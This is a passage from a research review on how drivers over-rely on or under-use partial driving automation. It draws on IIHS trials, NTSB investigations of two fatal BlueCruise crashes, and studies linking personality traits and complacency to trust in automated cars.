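How often drivers took both hands off the wheel varied even more. In group A, hands-off driving rose from 0.5% to 6.2% of Pilot Assist time, or just under four minutes in the second fortnight, while group B almost never let go. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020), a news release about the first ten Volvo drivers, reports a 17-fold increase over the month. IIHS later corrected the release for coding errors. In the later analysis, the odds of driving with both hands off the wheel rose about tenfold over the month, and the factor of 17 compares Pilot Assist with manual driving in the second fortnight.

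It is unclear why group C behaved so differently. Its cars steered for longer without interruption than group A's, and NTSB cites a 2025 study in which drivers did considerably more non-driving activities with a carmaker's later, more continuous system than with its earlier one. But group C also drove twice as much as either of the other groups, and its training emphasised the benefits of the automation, while the others heard more about its limits.

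Drivers also chose when to switch Pilot Assist on. Someone may switch it on in order to eat a sandwich, so the automation changes when she eats but perhaps not how much. The people still using it in the fourth week may have been those most at ease with it. Even so, the rise within groups A and B is hard to attribute to a general loosening of habits in a borrowed car, because distraction while driving by hand changed much less.

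A driver can eat while still watching the road. Two studies of everyday driving with Tesla's Autopilot, by Gaspar and Carney (2019) and Morando and colleagues (2021), examined where drivers looked. According to the NTSB's summary, both the average and the longest glances away from the road lasted longer under Level 2 automation than in manual driving.

IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* describes another month-long trial, which followed 14 people who had never used Autopilot or any similar system. IIHS reports that many soon learned to keep the car's attention reminders from escalating, and that some of them carried on with distracting activities.

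### Ignorance or choice

Drivers might look away because they don't know the system's limits, or because they know them and take the risk. The remedy depends on the reason, since a better manual would help only drivers who don't know the limits.

A survey of regular users gives some support to the idea that drivers rely too much on automation out of ignorance. Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli (2024), in *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems*, questioned 200 users of General Motors' Super Cruise, 202 of Nissan's ProPILOT Assist and 202 of Tesla's Autopilot. All three groups said they were more likely to do other things while using the system than while driving unassisted. According to IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022), 53% of Super Cruise users, 42% of Autopilot users and 12%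 of ProPILOT Assist users were comfortable treating the car as self-driving.

Each group had about 200 people, so sampling error cannot explain the gap between ProPILOT Assist and the other two. IIHS suspects that design and marketing contributed. Super Cruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel, and its television advertisements showed drivers clapping along to a song. The name Autopilot brings aircraft to mind. But owners chose their cars, and the groups differed in age and sex. Most Super Cruise owners were over 50 and most were men, a quarter of Autopilot owners were under 35, and ProPILOT Assist owners were a more even mix. The survey cannot separate the car's effect on its owners from differences in who bought it.

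Some Level 2 systems stay on when the driver nudges the wheel within the lane. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* reports that most owners believe their system does this, whether or not it does, so many are mistaken. Owners whose cars do allow it were 40% to 48% less likely than other owners to say they intended to drive hands-free. The design seems to be linked to safer intentions even though many owners misunderstand it.

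Interviews with Tesla drivers suggest that misuse is more a choice than a misunderstanding. For *I will raise my hand and say ‘I over-trust Autopilot’*, Nordhoff and Hagenzieker (2024) interviewed 103 users between February and June 2022. Most participants (79%) correctly said that Autopilot does not make driving autonomous, and 90% knew that it requires hands on the wheel. Yet a correct understanding did not prevent misuse. One participant felt safe enough to look away from the road "for a couple minutes". Another had written an entire email at the wheel of a Tesla with no camera monitoring the driver, and said this was impossible in a Tesla that had one.

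The same drivers trusted two Tesla systems to very different degrees. Among them, 93% trusted Autopilot, which mainly handles motorways, and more than half of those trusted it a lot. Only 42% trusted Full Self-Driving Beta, an early version of Tesla's system for city streets, and 36% distrusted it. Tesla had warned Beta users by email that the system might do the wrong thing at the worst time. The drivers' trust roughly followed what each system could do, though some still looked away when using Autopilot, which they trusted more.

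Nordhoff and Hagenzieker recruited through social media groups, and 91% of their participants were men and 30% were engineers, so their high level of knowledge may not be typical of ordinary owners. The two surveys also asked different questions, and a person can be comfortable treating a car as self-driving while knowing that it isn't. Drivers probably rely too much on automation both because they misunderstand it and because they choose to, and the interviews show that correcting the misunderstanding would leave much of the deliberate overreliance in place.

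People who work in transport worry about both. In July 2026, Economist Enterprise, a division of The Economist Group, published a survey of more than 1,000 specialists in ten car-producing countries. *Misuse of Driver-Assistance Systems Biggest Risk to Road Safety, Survey Finds* (2026), a Reuters story in Claims Journal, reports that 30% named human misunderstanding or misuse of driving assistance as the leading cause of safety problems. Two-thirds thought advertising overstated what the systems can do. The survey, funded by the brake maker Brembo, measures professional opinion, not crashes, and the 30% figure doesn't separate drivers who misunderstand the car from those who knowingly misuse it.

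### Two crashes with BlueCruise

The NTSB's latest investigations of Level 2 systems concern two crashes in early 2024, in which Ford Mustang Mach-Es hit stationary vehicles and killed three people in total. Both drivers were using BlueCruise, which steers on approved motorways while the driver's hands are off the wheel. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked or swerved.

At 9:48 p.m. in San Antonio, Texas, a 44-year-old man was driving a Ford to a charging station when it struck a stationary Honda in the middle lane at 74.7 mph (120 km/h). The road was straight and lit, and he could have seen the Honda from 1,300 feet (about 400 metres) away, or 12 seconds before impact. Another driver had swerved around it moments earlier.

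Ford's records show that he spent four of the last five seconds before the crash looking at the central screen, which showed his route. His longest look at the road in that time lasted 0.4 seconds, in which the car covered 13 metres. He had received warnings to watch the road 29 and 8 seconds before the crash. NTSB estimates that his eyes were off the road for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds, although he later told Ford that he had "definitely" been paying attention.

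The NTSB judged that the probable cause was distraction stemming from over-reliance. The driver had bought the car new and driven it nearly 12,000 miles, and investigators took this and his remarks to Ford as signs that he knew the system's limits. That inference is weak on one point, because the owner's manual omits one of those limits. Above 65 mph (105 km/h), Ford's adaptive cruise control does not slow down for a vehicle that its sensors have never registered as moving. Ford chose this so that the car would not brake suddenly for signs and bridges. A driver could have read the whole manual and still expected the car to slow for the Honda.

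Ford also told investigators that it would not expect emergency braking in that generation of cars to recognise a stationary vehicle at such a speed in the dark. Ford's driver-monitoring software failed too, rating him attentive throughout the last five seconds. The NTSB lists the automation's inability to detect the Honda as a contributing factor, along with the Honda's position. The Honda's driver had a blood alcohol level about four times the Texas standard.

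The other crash, in Philadelphia, resembles the case of the driver who watches and does nothing. At 3:16 a.m., a 23-year-old woman was driving at about 72 mph (116 km/h) through roadworks with a 45 mph (72 km/h) limit. She hit a car whose driver had stopped to help another motorist, and both men died. The monitoring software registered her gaze as forward throughout the last five seconds before the crash. A single image from the car's camera shows her holding what looks like a phone, and NTSB concluded that she was probably using it, which Ford's monitor would not have warned her about.

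Her estimated blood alcohol was 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, against a legal limit of 0.08, and cannabis may have added to her impairment. She was also speeding. The stopped cars would have been in view for about five seconds at her speed, compared with almost eight at the speed limit, assuming no other vehicle blocked the view. The NTSB named impairment and distraction as the probable cause and attributed the distraction to her over-reliance on BlueCruise and misuse of the system.

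Over-reliance is harder to establish here than in San Antonio. Investigators did not interview the driver or find out how familiar she was with BlueCruise. A drunk driver looking at a phone might well have hit the same car without automation. The evidence against the design is stronger on speed. BlueCruise kept her at 27 mph over the limit because Ford did not require drivers to use the function that adapts the car's speed to road signs. Even with that function on, a driver could set the car to travel 20 mph over the limit.

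NTSB asked Ford to make its driver monitoring harder for drivers to satisfy without paying attention to the road, keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is in use, and restrain speeding. It asked the road safety regulator NHTSA to require better monitoring in all new Level 2 cars. In earlier investigations of Level 2 crashes, NTSB had also found that drivers were inattentive because they relied too much on the automation. One of them, in Mountain View, California, was playing a game on his phone.

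None of this shows how often over-reliance ends in a crash. Ford reported 35 Level 2 incidents to NHTSA between July 2021 and December 2025, three of them fatal, but NTSB considers the national data incomplete. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks after it happened, from the driver's post on an online forum.

### Who switches assistance off, and why

Under-reliance rarely leads to a crash, so investigators examine it in less detail than over-reliance. It is also harder to identify, because leaving a system off is a mistake only if the system would have helped. Reagan and colleagues distinguish systems that avoid crashes, such as automatic emergency braking, from those that make driving more comfortable, such as adaptive cruise control and lane centring. Cars with crash-avoidance systems have repeatedly had lower crash rates than cars without them.

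The safety evidence for partial automation is much weaker. IIHS found little evidence that it prevents crashes, although the insurance claims and police records it examined did not show whether the system was on at the time. A driver who leaves Level 2 off may therefore lose little more than some relief from the work of driving, whereas one who disables emergency braking loses real protection.

Drivers rely on automation both too much and too little. In the summer of 2026, the polling company Censuswide surveyed 1,350 British motorists for the car dealership group Dick Lovett. Carscoops' *One In Five Drivers Switches Off The Safety Tech* reports that 25.9% of owners whose cars have adaptive cruise control never switch it on, and another 7% would not know how. Nearly 18% avoid lane-keeping assistance, and 21.3% disable automatic emergency braking. Many complained that the systems step in too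 aggressively and cause more trouble than they prevent.

Most of these functions are below Level 2, and the figures combine very different drivers. Someone who drives only in town has little use for cruise control, so not using it doesn't necessarily mean they distrust it. Drivers have to disable emergency braking deliberately, so the 21.3% figure is a better sign of under-reliance, though a driver whose car keeps braking for shadows may have good reason to turn it off.

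The Volvo trial shows under-reliance on the kind of road that Level 2 systems suit best. The 29 drivers received an explanation of the system and practised with a researcher beside them, yet they drove manually for 62% of their time on motorways and similar roads. Pilot Assist accounted for 28% of the driving in the first fortnight and 16% in the second. Some drivers were paying less attention with the system on, even though the group as a whole was using it less. A carmaker that looked only at average hours of use would see growing caution and miss the reduced attention.

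Reagan and colleagues did not establish why use declined. The novelty may have worn off, or the drivers may have encountered situations that Pilot Assist handled badly.

Several drivers interviewed by Nordhoff and Hagenzieker disliked how hesitantly Full Self-Driving Beta moved, which made them feel unsafe or worry about the cars behind. One distrusted it after hearing her husband's accounts of using it, and another was waiting for other people to use it successfully first. Drivers also switched the automation off because of bad weather and awkward road layouts, as Nordhoff had found earlier. Much of this caution looks like sound judgement, given Tesla's warning about the Beta.

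One participant's story is a better fit for under-reliance. Autopilot frightened him at first because it followed the car ahead too closely. Nobody had shown him that he could change the following distance, which Tesla had set to the shortest value. Once he raised the setting from 1 to 6, he came to see Autopilot as "absolutely the best thing possible". A questionnaire in his first week would have shown that he was anxious and distrusted automation, but the main cause was the default following distance.

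There is little evidence on which drivers leave assistance off. Age alone may not predict it, since some older drivers rely on the automation because driving has become difficult. Carscoops, citing the New York Times, describes a 72-year-old Tesla owner who struggles to see at night and credits the car with avoiding a pedestrian. In the Delft interviews, participants with poor eyesight or slower reflexes also felt safer with the automation. It may help them, but they are also less able to notice when it fails, which drivers of Level 2 cars must still do.

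Other drivers attributed their wariness of the technology to their personality. One told Nordhoff and Hagenzieker, "I am a cautious person, so I never trust it completely." Yet this driver had bought the car and agreed to talk about using it.

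## Broad personality traits and trust

The driver who blamed distrust on being "a cautious person" was assuming that a lasting personality trait makes someone wary of a car that steers itself. Psychologists usually test such explanations with the Big Five, a model of five broad personality traits. According to *The leading role of personality in concerns about autonomous vehicles*, people high in neuroticism are anxious and handle stress poorly. Those high in extraversion are energetic and enjoy crowded social occasions, and those high in openness are curious and like new experiences. People low in agreeableness are sceptical and suspicious and put their own interests first. Highly conscientious people are orderly, dutiful and cautious.

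Caution counts as conscientiousness, but people can also look cautious because they worry, which is part of neuroticism. To tell the two traits apart, researchers ask people to rate how well statements such as "someone who gets nervous easily" or "someone who does a thorough job" describe them.

### What each trait should do to trust

In *Personality Openness Predicts Driver Trust in Automated Driving*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2020) predicted that extraverts would trust the automation more, because it frees them to do other things on the way. They thought agreeable people, who tend to trust others and cooperate well, might treat the car as a partner. For conscientiousness, they relied on an earlier study by Chien and colleagues, in which conscientious people started out with more trust in automation in general. They expected neurotic drivers to trust the car less, because anxious people find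 uncertainty hard and drivers face it when they may have to take over at any moment.

Li and colleagues also predicted that more open people would trust automation less, because they enjoy intellectual challenge and automation takes the challenge out of driving. This is the weakest of the five arguments, since a driver can dislike a car for being boring and still trust it. Nordhoff and Lehtonen (2025), in *Examining the effect of personality on user acceptance of conditionally automated vehicles*, agreed on the direction of the other four traits but predicted the reverse for openness, on the grounds that open people are readier to use new technology. Both predictions are plausible, so the theory gives little help in judging a surprising result about openness.

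### Twenty-four emergencies in a simulator

Li and colleagues recruited 32 students at Zhejiang University in China and obtained usable data from 28, half of them men, with an average age of 23. None had tried automated driving before. Each student filled in a personality questionnaire with eight statements per trait, then spent about 40 minutes in a moving simulator on a 50-kilometre city drive. The car drove itself at Level 2 while the student added numbers on a tablet.

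The students faced 24 emergencies, roughly one every two minutes. In each, there was a crash ahead in the student's lane, another car cut in and braked hard, or pedestrians crossed the road. If a student never intervened, the automation would handle 22 of these and the other two would end in an accident. Li and colleagues warned the students that the car could fail but did not describe the emergencies. For each accident, they deducted 5 yuan from a maximum payment of 50 yuan.

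The researchers measured trust in three ways. After the drive, the students answered a seven-item version of the Jian questionnaire. Eye-tracking glasses recorded how often and for how long they looked up from the arithmetic at the road, mirrors or steering wheel. The simulator logged how many emergencies they took over in and how far they were from the danger when they did. The average student scored 3.92 out of 7 for trust, spent 65% of the time looking up, and took over in about ten of the 24 emergencies.

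Openness correlated with every measure. Students who scored higher on openness reported less trust (r = −0.53), looked up more often (0.49) and for longer in total (0.39), took over in more emergencies (0.45), and did so further from the danger (0.41). More extraverted students also reported less trust (−0.39), contrary to the prediction, but they did not behave differently, and the correlation was no longer significant after Li and colleagues controlled for driving experience. The other three traits did not correlate significantly with any measure.

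Li and colleagues treated the extra watching as a sign of distrust, but it was also what a Level 2 driver is supposed to do. Taking over in most emergencies was sensible too, since the students could not know which two would go wrong. The results therefore don't establish that the open students trusted the car too little or that the others trusted it too much. Some of the extra watching may also have come from curiosity about what the car would do next, although curiosity would not explain the lower trust scores.

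### A taxi with nobody at the wheel

Passengers in real driverless cars showed the opposite pattern. In *An Exploration of Users’ Trust in and Willingness to Pay*, Wang, Hu and colleagues took 30 people aged 18 to 36 on a trip in Guangzhou in late 2023. The participants, none of whom had been in an automated vehicle before, rode about 15 kilometres through city traffic in commercial taxis operated by Pony.ai, with two experimenters in the car and no driver. They answered six questions about trust before and after the ride.

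The ride raised average trust by 0.74 points on a seven-point scale, and riders who scored higher on openness trusted the car more. The p-value for the link with openness, the probability of finding a link at least this strong if none existed, was 0.003. Li and colleagues had linked openness to lower trust, with the same p-value.

Wang and colleagues' result is fragile. They began with a long list of possible predictors and removed the least useful ones step by step, which tends to exaggerate the importance of the rest. When they repeated the analysis with only the 20 riders who held a driving licence, openness was no longer a predictor. The taxis also never failed, so the study can't show how open people react when a car makes mistakes.

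### Nine countries and one statement per trait

Nordhoff and Lehtonen analysed a much larger dataset, from an online survey in February 2021. In it, 9,339 car drivers in Brazil, China, France, Germany, Hungary, Japan, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States gave their opinions of Level 3 cars. The respondents had no experience of such a car, so the survey measured their trust in the idea of one.

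The table compares the correlations with those from the simulator. For Li and colleagues, it uses the questionnaire score and adds 95% confidence intervals calculated from the sample size.

| Trait | Li and colleagues, 28 students at Level 2 | 95% interval | Nordhoff and Lehtonen, 9,339 drivers asked about Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | −0.53 | −0.75 to −0.20 | 0.05 |
| Conscientiousness | −0.24 | −0.56 to 0.15 | −0.12 |
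| Extraversion | −0.39 | −0.67 to −0.02 | 0.08 |
| Agreeableness | −0.01 | −0.38 to 0.36 | 0.02 |
| Neuroticism | 0.15 | −0.24 to 0.50 | −0.19 |

Of the five traits in the survey, neuroticism had the strongest link with trust, but the link was weak (r = −0.19). If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, about 56 of every 100 drivers who are more neurotic than average trust automated cars less than average, and the other 44 trust them more. All five traits together explained 7% of the variance in trust.

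Conscientious drivers trusted the car slightly less in both studies, although both research teams had predicted they would trust it more. The survey correlation is unlikely to be due to chance, but the one among the 28 students could easily be. Perhaps conscientious people are reluctant to let a machine drive because they like to do a thorough job themselves.

The wording of the survey may have distorted these figures. Nordhoff and Lehtonen measured trust with two negative statements, about being suspicious of the cars and hesitant to use them, and reversed the answers. They had planned two statements per trait but dropped one of each pair because it was too weakly related to the trait. Agreeing with any of the five that remained, such as having "an active imagination", raises the score for that trait. Some people tend to agree with whatever they read. They get high scores on every trait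 and a low score for trust, which pushes all five correlations downwards.

The answers about intending to use a Level 3 car fit this suspicion. Those statements were positively worded, and intention correlated 0.19 with openness, 0.14 with agreeableness and 0.02 with neuroticism, all higher than the corresponding figures for trust. Intention and trust differ, so the comparison is only suggestive, but the true link between neuroticism and trust may be weaker than −0.19.

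The results also varied by country. With the other traits held constant, the coefficient for neuroticism was −0.57 in China and between −0.08 and −0.24 in the other countries. Personality also explained 36% of the variance in how useful people expected the car to be in China, compared with at most 12% in any other country. Chinese respondents may have used the rating scales differently, so the −0.57 needs confirmation before a carmaker acts on it.

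Nationality alone cannot explain Li and colleagues' negative result for openness. They studied Chinese students, but in the Chinese part of the survey, openness went with slightly higher trust (0.09).

### How much 28 drivers can show

A correlation of −0.53 looks much more important than one of −0.19, but it came from 28 people. To find the range of true values compatible with it, statisticians first convert r to a quantity, z, whose sampling error depends almost entirely on the sample size:

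z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)]

For r = −0.53, z is −0.59. The standard error, the typical size of the sampling error, is 1/√(n − 3) = 1/√25 = 0.2. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from −0.98 to −0.20. Converting those limits back to correlations gives −0.75 and −0.20. Openness might therefore explain anywhere from 4% to more than half of the variance in trust.

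The same calculation for the 9,339 survey respondents gives a standard error of about 0.01. The interval for openness runs from 0.03 to 0.07, and for neuroticism from −0.21 to −0.17. These narrow intervals don't account for errors caused by badly worded statements or unrepresentative respondents.

Li and colleagues also tested many correlations. Five traits and five measures of trust make 25 pairs, and they accepted any p-value below 0.05. If no trait had any relation to trust, and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95²⁵, or 72%. The Bonferroni correction guards against this by dividing the limit by the number of tests:

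0.05 / 25 = 0.002

Their smallest p-value was 0.003, so even the link between openness and the trust score narrowly misses the corrected limit.

The Bonferroni correction is strict when measures overlap. The two takeover measures correlated at 0.94, so they were nearly the same measure. Counting them as one would leave 20 tests and a significance threshold of 0.0025, which the result would still not meet.

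Li and colleagues have two better replies. First, they had given a reason to expect a negative link with openness, though they had made a prediction for every trait and only this one was significant in the expected direction. Second, all five openness correlations were significant and pointed the same way, whereas random false alarms would be more scattered. But all five came from the same 28 people. If the most open students in this small group happened to be wary drivers for some other reason, that would show up in their answers, glances and takeovers alike.

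Small samples also exaggerate the effects they detect. With 28 people, a correlation has to be stronger than about ±0.37 to be significant at the usual threshold. If the true correlation were −0.20, a study of this size would find it significant only about one time in six, and only when it overestimated the correlation nearly twofold. The small sample also makes the study weak evidence against a link between neuroticism and trust. Its interval for that trait includes the −0.19 from the survey, so the two results are compatible. A researcher would need about 215 drivers to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of −0.19.

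### Why the openness results disagree

Chance alone probably doesn't explain the disagreement about openness, because the simulator study's interval ends at −0.20 and the survey's starts at 0.03. The simulator result was picked as the strongest of 25, which makes its interval less trustworthy than it looks, but the studies also differed in how they measured openness and what they asked drivers to do.

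The survey's measure of openness was crude. A single statement about imagination misses the taste for novelty and intellectual challenge, which Li and colleagues thought mattered most. Random error in a short scale also weakens correlations, by an amount that depends on reliability, the share of variance in the scores that reflects real differences between people:

observed r = true r × √(reliability of trait scale × reliability of trust scale)

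If the single statement has a reliability of 0.5 and the trust scale 0.8, the square root of their product is 0.63, and a true correlation of −0.53 would appear as −0.34. A correlation of that size would be easy to detect in a survey of more than 9,000 people. Random error in short scales can make a strong negative link look moderate, but it cannot make it look slightly positive. Short scales matter more for neuroticism, where the observed −0.19 could correspond to a true correlation of about −0.30 if the statement were equally unreliable.

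The taxi study makes the short scale an even less likely explanation, because Wang and colleagues used a questionnaire from the same Chinese Big Five family as Li and colleagues and still found an association in the opposite direction.

The level of automation is a more promising explanation. More open people had less trust in Level 2 automation and more trust in a taxi that needs no driver, while openness made almost no difference to trust in imagined Level 3 cars. Curious people might enjoy being driven by a machine but dislike having to supervise one while doing arithmetic. Li and colleagues suggest that the arithmetic was so easy that it may have bored the more open students, though they did not measure boredom.

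However, the studies differed in much more than automation level. The students had been through 24 emergencies in 40 minutes, the survey respondents had been through none, and the taxi passengers had enjoyed a smooth ride. A fair test would use one simulator and a full-length personality questionnaire, and randomly assign drivers to Level 2 or Level 3 instructions.

Experience with the automation may also matter. *Personality Affects Dispositional Trust and History-Based Trust in Different Ways* (Liang, Gao and colleagues, 2023) is a follow-up by several of the same researchers. In it, people higher in neuroticism had lower dispositional trust, before any use of the system, and people higher in openness had lower trust once they had interacted with it. This would explain why neuroticism stood out in a survey of inexperienced people and openness stood out in a simulator study.

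The follow-up makes it less likely that the original finding was a fluke, although a check by an independent team would be better. The finding doesn't fit the taxi study, in which openness went with higher trust across ratings made before and after the ride. It also doesn't fit a study by Kraus and colleagues, described in *Supporting Cognition With Modern Technology*, which found no link between openness and trust in automated driving. In that study, other traits influenced trust through how much people liked technology and trusted other people.

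For now, openness is a poor basis for predicting whether a driver will trust a Level 2 car. The simulator finding may hold for bored young drivers supervising the automation and facing frequent emergencies, but nobody has shown that it applies to owners on an ordinary commute.

### Neuroticism among people who use Level 2

The evidence on neuroticism is more consistent, and some of it comes from people who drive partially automated cars. Nordhoff, Stapel and colleagues surveyed 628 users of Level 2 cars between November 2020 and January 2021 for *Do driver's characteristics … influence how drivers use partial automation?* (2023). They recruited through owners' clubs, online forums, Tesla charging stations in the Netherlands and staff at Toyota Motor Europe. Men made up 81% of the sample, and 81% of all respondents used steering and speed assistance together at least once a week.

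Nordhoff and colleagues found that more neurotic users trusted their cars less (β = −0.18) and felt less safe in them (β = −0.41). Extraversion predicted neither. The researchers used a ten-item questionnaire with two statements per trait, and they dropped the scales for openness, conscientiousness and agreeableness because the statements did not measure those traits well enough. For example, the two openness statements were about having an active imagination and having artistic interests, but people's answers to them were not closely enough related.

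The coefficients came from a structural equation model, which estimates many relations at once, including those between questionnaire answers and the attitudes behind them. The comparative fit index (CFI) is a common measure of how well such a model reproduces the relations in the data. Its maximum is 1, and Nordhoff and colleagues required at least 0.90. Their basic model of trust, perceived safety and use had a CFI of 0.94, but this fell to 0.83 when they added driver characteristics and the car's performance. Although the larger model passed another of their fit tests, its low CFI is a reason to have little confidence in its exact coefficients.

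The simpler correlations in the same data don't depend on that model, and they are in the same direction as its results. Neuroticism correlated −0.12 with trust and −0.35 with perceived safety. The difference is probably due in part to wording. The neuroticism scale includes getting nervous easily, and the perceived-safety scale includes feeling anxious in the car, so a person who reports being nervous in general will naturally report being nervous at 120 km/h. The trust statements are about more specific matters, such as whether the car keeps its lane and its distance.

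The quality of the automation had a larger effect on trust than neuroticism did. Users trusted their cars more if the cars reliably detected lane markings (β = 0.38) or accelerated and braked smoothly (β = 0.33). Users rated this performance themselves, so more trusting people may have given higher ratings. Even so, a carmaker would probably gain more trust by improving lane detection than by identifying customers high in neuroticism.

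The effect on use is smaller still. Trust predicted how often people used the automation, with a coefficient of 0.47. Multiplying the two steps gives the influence of neuroticism on use that runs through trust:

−0.18 × 0.47 = −0.08

One standard deviation more neuroticism would thus be associated with 0.08 standard deviations less use by this route. This estimate has the same weaknesses as the model it came from. The sample also excluded anyone who used the automation less than once a month, including nervous owners who had tried it and given up, so the true influence could be larger.

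### Traits compared with opinions of the car

Small effects might still be useful if nothing else predicted trust better. In *Predicting Trust In Autonomous Vehicles*, Kaufman, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared personality with many other possible predictors. They noted that earlier findings conflicted. Ferronato and Bashir had found extraverts less trusting of automation, while Böckle and colleagues had found them more trusting. Such studies usually measured only a few characteristics, so nobody could tell how much personality mattered compared with other factors.

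Kaufman and colleagues surveyed 1,457 people about vehicles that drive without any human intervention. Most respondents were students at a large US university, their average age was 21, and 74% were women. The survey covered personality, cultural values, self-esteem, driving style, experience with technology, trust in institutions and opinions about the risks and benefits of the vehicles. The researchers averaged responses to ten statements into a trust score and divided people into high-trust and low-trust groups. They then trained machine-learning models to predict each person's group from 130 items of information.

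The best program was right 85.8% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Its accuracy was 84.6% when it used only the opinions about risks and benefits, and 73.8% when it used everything except those opinions. In the latter case, the most useful information was how far people trusted technology companies and carmakers and whether they thought the technology was feasible. The highest-ranked psychological characteristic, a dislike of unpredictability, came tenth.

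The low-trust and high-trust groups hardly differed on the Big Five personality traits. Kaufman and colleagues expressed each difference as Cohen's d, the gap between the group averages in standard deviations. The low-trust group was slightly more neurotic (0.17) and conscientious (0.15), and the high-trust group was slightly more extraverted (0.15). Agreeableness (0.09) and openness (0.08) differed even less. The groups differed much more in their overall rating of the cars' risks against their benefits (1.66).

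Suppose someone picks one person at random from each group and guesses that the more neurotic one belongs to the low-trust group. If scores follow a bell curve, this guess would be right about 55% of the time. A guess based on the rating of risks and benefits would be right about 88% of the time.

The openness result also weakens the idea that automation level explains the earlier disagreement. If open people trusted cars more as the driver's role shrank, they should have trusted these fully automated cars more. The high-trust group was slightly less open, though the difference could be due to chance. The pattern may appear only when people ride in the car, but so far the evidence for that comes from only 30 taxi passengers.

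Opinions about risk and benefit predict trust partly because the trust score measured similar opinions. It included statements that the cars would be dangerous and that using one would be a good idea. Someone who has just rated the cars as all risk and no benefit is unlikely to disagree with the first statement or agree with the second. The 84.6% figure partly reflects people answering similar questions consistently, so it overstates what a carmaker would learn by asking customers about risk.

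That problem doesn't explain the traits' weak link to trust, because the comparison of the two groups on each trait didn't use the risk questions. The comparison also counts against an indirect effect, in which nervous people trust the car less because they consider it riskier. In that case, the neuroticism score would add nothing for a program that already has the risk rating, but the low-trust group would still be clearly more neurotic, and the difference was slight.

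Kaufman and colleagues used the same ten-item personality questionnaire that Nordhoff and colleagues had problems with, so random error probably reduced the measured differences. If the neuroticism scale had a reliability of 0.5, the true gap in neuroticism would be about 0.24 standard deviations instead of 0.17. That would be roughly a seventh of the gap in opinions about risk and benefit.

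## Narrower dispositions that predict reliance

Broad traits may predict little about automated driving because they apply to so many other situations. A neurotic person worries about exams, quarrels and medical results, and perhaps also about a car that steers itself. A narrower disposition, such as a dislike of checking machines, applies to far fewer. Ajzen and Fishbein, whose theory Lee and See used to separate trust from reliance, held that an attitude predicts an action best when both are equally specific. If so, asking drivers how they feel about checking machines should predict how often they will look at the road better than asking whether they get nervous.

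A question can also be too similar to the behaviour it is meant to predict. If Marta says that she reads messages on the motorway, her answer will predict what she does there but not explain why she does it.

### How broad traits could act through narrower ones

Kraus and colleagues proposed a hierarchical model of trust in automated driving, in which broad traits influence narrower dispositions and these influence trust. According to *Supporting Cognition With Modern Technology*, they found that people higher in neuroticism had less affinity for technology, meaning they enjoyed dealing with it less, and that people with less affinity trusted automated driving less. More extraverted and more agreeable people trusted other people more, and this went with more trust in automated driving.

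A broad trait often has only a faint influence along such a path because the coefficients multiply, as they did for neuroticism and the use of Level 2 cars. For example, if the coefficient from neuroticism to technology affinity were −0.30 and the one from affinity to trust were 0.30 (invented figures, but of a size common in this research), the product would be −0.09. A researcher would need about 85 drivers for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.30, but about 970 for one of 0.09. Neuroticism could therefore influence trust and still be almost useless for predicting it.

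The direction of the arrows in such a model comes from theory, because correlations alone can't establish that neuroticism makes people dislike technology. The model's final outcome is also trust, so it doesn't cover use of the technology.

### Technology affinity on real roads

Halama, Thüring and Brandenburg (2023), in *The Effects of Type of Road and Driver Personality on Drivers’ Automation*, observed 38 people aged 24 to 54 driving a Tesla Model S round a 24-kilometre loop in the north of Berlin. None had used a Level 2 car before. Whenever the car offered it, they could switch on automated speed control, alone or together with steering. Halama and colleagues call this a handover, because the driver hands control to the car. Experimenters noted whether the driver had handed over control on each of six stretches of about two minutes.

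Drivers with more affinity for technology handed over control on a larger share of the stretches (r = 0.46), and more neurotic drivers did so on a smaller share (r = −0.40). The other four Big Five traits had no significant correlation with handovers. With 38 drivers, the 95% intervals run from roughly 0.16 to 0.68 for affinity and from −0.64 to −0.09 for neuroticism, so the study doesn't establish that affinity for technology, the narrower disposition, predicts handovers better than neuroticism does.

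The drivers used some automation on 207 of the 228 stretches, so both correlations depend on who drove the other 21 by hand. If a few drivers had chosen differently, the correlations could have changed noticeably. The drivers had also volunteered to drive a Tesla, and they averaged 5.05 out of 6 for technology affinity. They filled in the questionnaires after the drive, when someone who had just enjoyed the car might well have reported liking technology more.

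Drivers' ratings of the system's usefulness on a particular stretch correlated 0.43 with handing over control, compared with 0.25 for their ratings of trust. They drove without automation more often on rural stretches (13%) than on motorway stretches (5%).

A driver who hands over control at every opportunity and keeps watching the road is doing what Level 2 requires. The Berlin results are therefore more relevant to under-reliance than to over-reliance. They suggest that Peter, who hardly uses his system, may be less fond of technology than Marta, but not that her fondness for it makes her look away from the road.

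### Trusting machines and bothering to check them

Researchers measure dispositional trust in automation, also called the propensity to trust machines, with statements such as "I usually trust machines until there is a reason not to". Complacency potential is a general tendency to check automation less than one should. A person can have low trust and still be complacent, because someone who is busy may fail to check a machine that they don't trust much.

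The first complacency scale, which Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman published in 1993, mostly measured trust. One of its statements is that automatic landing systems have made air travel safer, and another is about feeling safer depositing money at a cash machine than with a human teller. The researchers analysed the answers of 139 people and sorted the statements into four groups, labelled confidence, reliance, trust and safety.

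Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, gave the 12 published statements to 475 online workers and could not reproduce this structure. The comparative fit index was 0.71 for the four groups and 0.76 for a single scale, both well below the usual threshold of 0.90. In three of the groups, Cronbach's alpha was below 0.40, so answers to the statements within each group had little in common. Many researchers had nevertheless combined all the statements into one complacency score.

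Merritt and colleagues wrote ten new statements that mention no particular machine. Many of them describe a person with a lot to do, because earlier experiments had found complacency mainly when operators had other tasks competing for their attention. The answers formed two scales of five statements each:

- The *alleviating workload* scale measures willingness to give work to automation, with statements such as "Automation should be used to ease people's workload".
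- The *monitoring* scale measures reluctance to check it, with statements such as "Constantly monitoring an automated system's performance is a waste of time". Researchers reverse the answers to two other statements, one of which is about watching automation carefully for errors even when busy.

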